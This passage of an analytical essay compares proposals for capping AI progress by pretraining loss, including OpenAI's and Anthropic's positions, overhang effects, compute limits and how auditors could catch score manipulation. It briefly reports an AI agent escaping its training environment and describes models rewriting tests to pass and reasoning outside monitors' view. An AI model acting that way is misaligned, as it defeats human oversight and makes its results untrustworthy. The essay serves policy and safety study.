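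Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about three of these weaknesses. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test dataset. The other two, the lack of a link to evaluations and the unknown floor, affect when to impose a limit, and Larsen and colleagues believe developers should already be slowing down. Their position is consistent for the first limit, which developers could set at today's best loss, but it doesn't help with the second and third, because nobody could tell how large a step each one allows.

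### Altman and Brockman's version

On 30 November 2026, eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman published a broader OpenAI proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles in a short commentary of the same title. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

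Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman recommend measuring progress by perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

They want a shared rule because a developer that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so each has a reason to wait for the rest. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, and they write that the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

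Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair for now, since a developer could endorse both principles without changing anything. The proposal would constrain developers if someone else decided whether their safeguards were sufficient.

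### Loss has no human reference point

A limit "relative to people" needs a measure on which people have a meaningful score. IQ is defined by ranking people against each other, with the average set at 100, but pretraining loss has no similar built-in comparison to people.

Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, compared people with language models in two experiments. In one, they measured how often people correctly guessed the next token of a text. In the other, people judged the relative likelihood of two possible tokens, which let the researchers estimate human perplexity without asking anyone for thousands of probabilities. In both, people did worse than even relatively small models such as GPT-3 Ada.

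The human perplexity is a rough estimate, since people have no practice at putting numbers on such judgments. But the result was the same when counting correct guesses, which doesn't require people to give numbers. Every model on OpenAI's chart, starting with GPT-3.5, is therefore almost certainly better than people at this task, although GPT-3.5 was far worse than a professional at most work. If "smarter than people" meant a lower loss than people, developers would have passed the limit before ChatGPT existed.

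The time horizon is a better measure for this purpose because it is stated as the time a skilled person needs for a task. It will also stop working at some point, since nobody can time a person on a task that no person can do. A limit for models well beyond human ability would have to be based on something else. Altman and Brockman's suggestion, whether people can still monitor the model, is a good candidate and doesn't require a human score for loss.

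### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This is an advantage for a limit, since a capability test needs a finished model. A developer can forecast the loss of a planned training run, change the plan if the forecast is below the limit, and stop the run early if the forecast proves wrong.

Kaplan shares OpenAI's broad aim, which he describes as avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones still. But Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which oaoage summarises:

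1. Loss doesn't show improvements from reinforcement learning.
2. Developers can change the number through their training setup or the format of the test.
3. A limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The first drawback is that models with the same loss can have very different abilities. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, points out that a limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to give a lower bound on its capabilities but not an upper one. This is a serious problem because a limit is meant to keep capabilities below a certain level.

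### Why a limit could reward reinforcement learning

Once a developer's base model reaches the agreed loss, spending more on pretraining can't produce a better base model within the rules. Suppose a developer would normally spend 70% of its training budget on pretraining and 30% on reinforcement learning. If it can reach the limit with 20% of the budget, it can spend the other 80% on reinforcement learning, almost three times its usual amount. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that labs would train smaller base models and put them through heavier, potentially less safe post-training.

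The safety concern is that reinforcement learning rewards results, which a model can sometimes achieve in ways its developer didn't intend. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might change the tests. More training under an imperfect reward gives a model more chances to learn such tricks.

Limiting loss could also make models easier to monitor. draganover argues that models with lower perplexity are harder to monitor because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. If a limit holds the base model fixed, further progress will depend more on written reasoning, which monitoring software can read. This benefit would shrink if heavy reinforcement learning made the written reasoning misleading, or if developers adopted designs such as looped transformers, which can increase unwritten reasoning without a matching fall in loss.

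Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger. Kaplan's argument is a good reason to limit post-training as well, but it doesn't show that a limit on loss would make AI more dangerous than no limit.

### Why research continues under a limit

A limit on loss restricts which models developers can train, but it doesn't stop them from learning how to train better ones. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that labs could find better training methods while they wait. Unused methods would accumulate, and developers could apply them all as soon as the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. Someone could also leak or steal the methods, which would help a developer that had never agreed to the limit.

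The invented example below shows how a limit would affect scores on a capability index. Without a limit, a company's models gain 16 points a year, 8 from better base models and 8 from better post-training. The limit holds base models fixed for a year but doesn't slow research on base models or post-training.

| Time | No limit | One-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 160 | 160 |
| After 12 months | 176 | 168 |
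| After 15 months | 180 | 180 |

In the three months after the limit ends, the company's models gain 12 points, three times the usual gain. Society gets a year of slower progress followed by a sudden jump, which may be harder to prepare for than steady progress.

Larsen and colleagues still think the delay could be worthwhile. An overhang is harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Developers may never use up the overhang if the limits last or loosen gradually. Nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. If developers move computing power away from capabilities research, for example, they can later move it back. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a version of the proposal that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

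Such a restriction would be hard to enforce, because much of this research uses small models whose loss is far above any limit. But the limit itself would probably slow some research. The most valuable past improvements showed their full benefit only in large training runs, and developers couldn't complete a run that would take the loss below the limit. The table therefore probably overstates the jump.

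Ivanov concludes from the 52% estimate that holding pretraining loss fixed could at most halve the pace of AI progress, if the result also applies to the leading closed models. Progress under a limit could be faster than that, because post-training would become one of the few ways left for developers to compete. This would not happen if post-training a fixed base model soon stopped producing gains.

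### Anthropic's counterproposal

Kaplan doesn't reject coordination. According to Faisal, he wants to replace a single limit on loss with three measures:

- the capability of the finished model, using a score such as the ECI
- direct tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research

Outside auditors would work inside the labs to check the results for models that outsiders can't use, since the models of most concern may never go on sale. For example, Anthropic uses the system with the lowest loss on its curve only internally.

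The first measure would have flagged o3, and the second relates much more directly than loss to the danger Pachocki wants to control. The third is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement but the hardest to measure, as METR's inconclusive assessment of Anthropic showed. All three require a model that already exists, so they can't replace a forecast made before training. According to oaoage, Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial and that there is no reliable science of alignment yet.

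In addition to its counterproposal, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters.

A waiting period doesn't depend on a precise measure of capability, because it applies to every new frontier model. But it ends after two weeks whether or not anyone has learned how to monitor the model, which is the problem Pachocki's milestones would solve. The two approaches are compatible, and Pachocki's wording already includes "other measurements".

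### How could a developer manipulate its score?

Developers normally want a low loss, so the usual worry is that test text has leaked into their training data. A developer close to a shared limit would instead want its base model to have a high loss while remaining as useful as possible.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss would never fall close to a limit. The model could still be arbitrarily capable, and could prove theorems and write most programs.

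Any evaluator would notice an infinite score, but less obvious methods exist. Suppose a developer mixes its model's probabilities with equal probabilities for every token:

$$p' = 0.9\,p + \frac{0.1}{V}$$

Here p is the model's original probability for a token, V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and p′ is the probability the evaluator sees. The loss on each token rises by at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, and by almost that much on well-predicted tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would rise from 0.761 to about 0.86, close to GPT-5.4's. After the test, the developer could recover the original probabilities exactly by reversing the formula.

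An evaluator could detect this trick by looking for the constant minimum probability. Training the model to be slightly underconfident on certain kinds of text would be harder to detect. A developer could also leave data that resembled the test text out of pretraining. If the test used code from large companies, for example, the developer could save such code for post-training, where it would improve the finished model without affecting the base model's score.

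Some cases may be unclear even if everyone is honest. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains models to predict several tokens at once, changes its tokenizer in an unusual way, or uses data that happens to worsen the loss. A company could have a legitimate reason to do any of these.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the developer's training methods and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any abilities the developer has hidden. The extra training should work well against simple tricks. For example, a model that had only learned to avoid the letter Z would soon start using it again. They expect that auditors would usually notice egregious cheating and that labs could then amend the standard.

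### Why use loss instead of a limit on compute?

Compute is the obvious alternative because governments already use it. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But according to Faisal, Kaplan repeats a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. A limit at that level would not have covered those models.

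A limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. If they keep improving at their historical rate, a developer with a fixed compute budget gains a factor of 2.7 in effective compute each year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, at a rate they can't measure well. A limit on loss doesn't have this problem, because a better method only lets the developer reach the same limit with less compute.

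Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who makes this argument, writing personally under the name Tenobrus. Tenobrus is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently. METR's Ajeya Cotra also calls perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible pacing systems.

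Compute is much harder to fake than loss, because large training runs need chips and electricity, and outsiders can at least estimate how much of each a company has. A compute limit can also include reinforcement learning, which a loss limit can't. Using both limits would cover more than using either alone, because the loss limit would account for better pretraining methods and the compute limit would restrict how far developers could shift to post-training.

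Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss even though they consider it incomplete. They think the benefit of having any real standard probably outweighs the risk that companies would treat a flawed one as sufficient and resist others, because developers could later extend the standard to post-training.

### A precedent for using loss as a trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), its framework for managing the risks of its models, used a related measure, effective compute, for the less demanding purpose of triggering more tests rather than an automatic stop. It required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which Anthropic could estimate from loss, and also every three months, to catch improvements in post-training.

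The 2024 version kept the fourfold increase as one sign that a model was notably more capable, and lengthened the interval for post-training improvements to six months. The 2026 version relies mainly on regular risk reports, along with a judgment about whether a new model is significantly more capable than those in the latest report. This is more flexible than a formula but leaves more to Anthropic's discretion.

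The fourfold rule would be hard to translate into a fixed step in loss. Under the same scaling-law assumptions as before, a fourfold increase lowers a loss of 0.761 by 0.049 if the irreducible loss is 0.50, but by only 0.021 if it is 0.65. OpenAI's internal model, with a loss of 0.732, would have triggered new tests if the irreducible loss is 0.65, but not if it is 0.50.

Even so, loss is better suited to triggering tests than to setting a limit. After a false alarm, the developer runs some unnecessary tests. Scheduled tests can still catch improvements from post-training that pretraining loss doesn't reflect. A limit has no such backup unless developers add other measures.

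### What would a shared test need?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a complete design for a loss test that all labs could use. The table separates ideas that people have proposed from inferences based on how loss behaves.

| Part of the test | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset for all labs | Makes losses comparable | Proposed by Larsen and colleagues |
| Outside auditors in the labs | Check internal models and look for manipulation | Proposed by Kaplan and by Larsen and colleagues |
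| A short round of extra training | Brings out hidden ability | Proposed by Larsen and colleagues |
| Tests of the finished model | Catch gains from post-training | Proposed by Kaplan |
| Secret, recent text of many kinds | Prevents leaks and targeted manipulation | Inference |
| Bits per byte | Corrects for most tokenizer differences | Inference |
| The same preceding text for every model | Prevents an advantage from longer context | Inference |
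| Reference models | Keep the limit constant when the text changes | Inference |

The test text is hard to keep secret because someone has to run the model on it. Developers won't send their most valuable models to an evaluator, and if the evaluator sends the text to a developer, it is no longer secret. The best compromise is probably for auditors to run the test on a secured machine inside the lab and use each set of text only once per developer. They would need unpublished code, prose, scientific writing and text in several languages, since a developer could more easily suppress a model's performance on one kind of text than on all of them.

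Replacing the text creates another problem, because the new text may be easier or harder to predict. The evaluator could keep several older models as references and score them on both texts. Suppose two of these models score 0.50 and 0.40 bits per byte on the old text, and 0.54 and 0.44 on the new text. A limit of 0.45 on the old text then becomes 0.49 on the new text. Reference models with different training data would help show whether the new text happened to favour one company.

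The limit should also include a small safety margin, because the usual score leaves out alternative tokenizations and so can overstate a model's loss. A model that measured exactly 0.490 bits per byte could really be at 0.488. This error always favours the developer, because a model's true loss can fall below the limit before its measured loss does.

Publishing the exact scores may not be necessary. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish its losses because they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. An evaluator could avoid this by announcing only whether each model was within the limit and giving the full results to a regulator.

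If a shared limit combines pretraining loss with capability tests, a developer should have to stop when a model crosses either threshold. If it had to stop only when a model crossed both, it could avoid the limit by keeping its models just short of one. With hypothetical thresholds of 0.89 for loss and 145 for the capability index, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the first and o3 the second, while GPT-4o would have crossed neither.

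Auditors can also check the two results against each other. A base model with a lower loss normally becomes a finished model that does better without written reasoning. If a model had a high loss but did unusually well without written reasoning, auditors should investigate whether the developer had manipulated the score or found a new design that the loss didn't capture.
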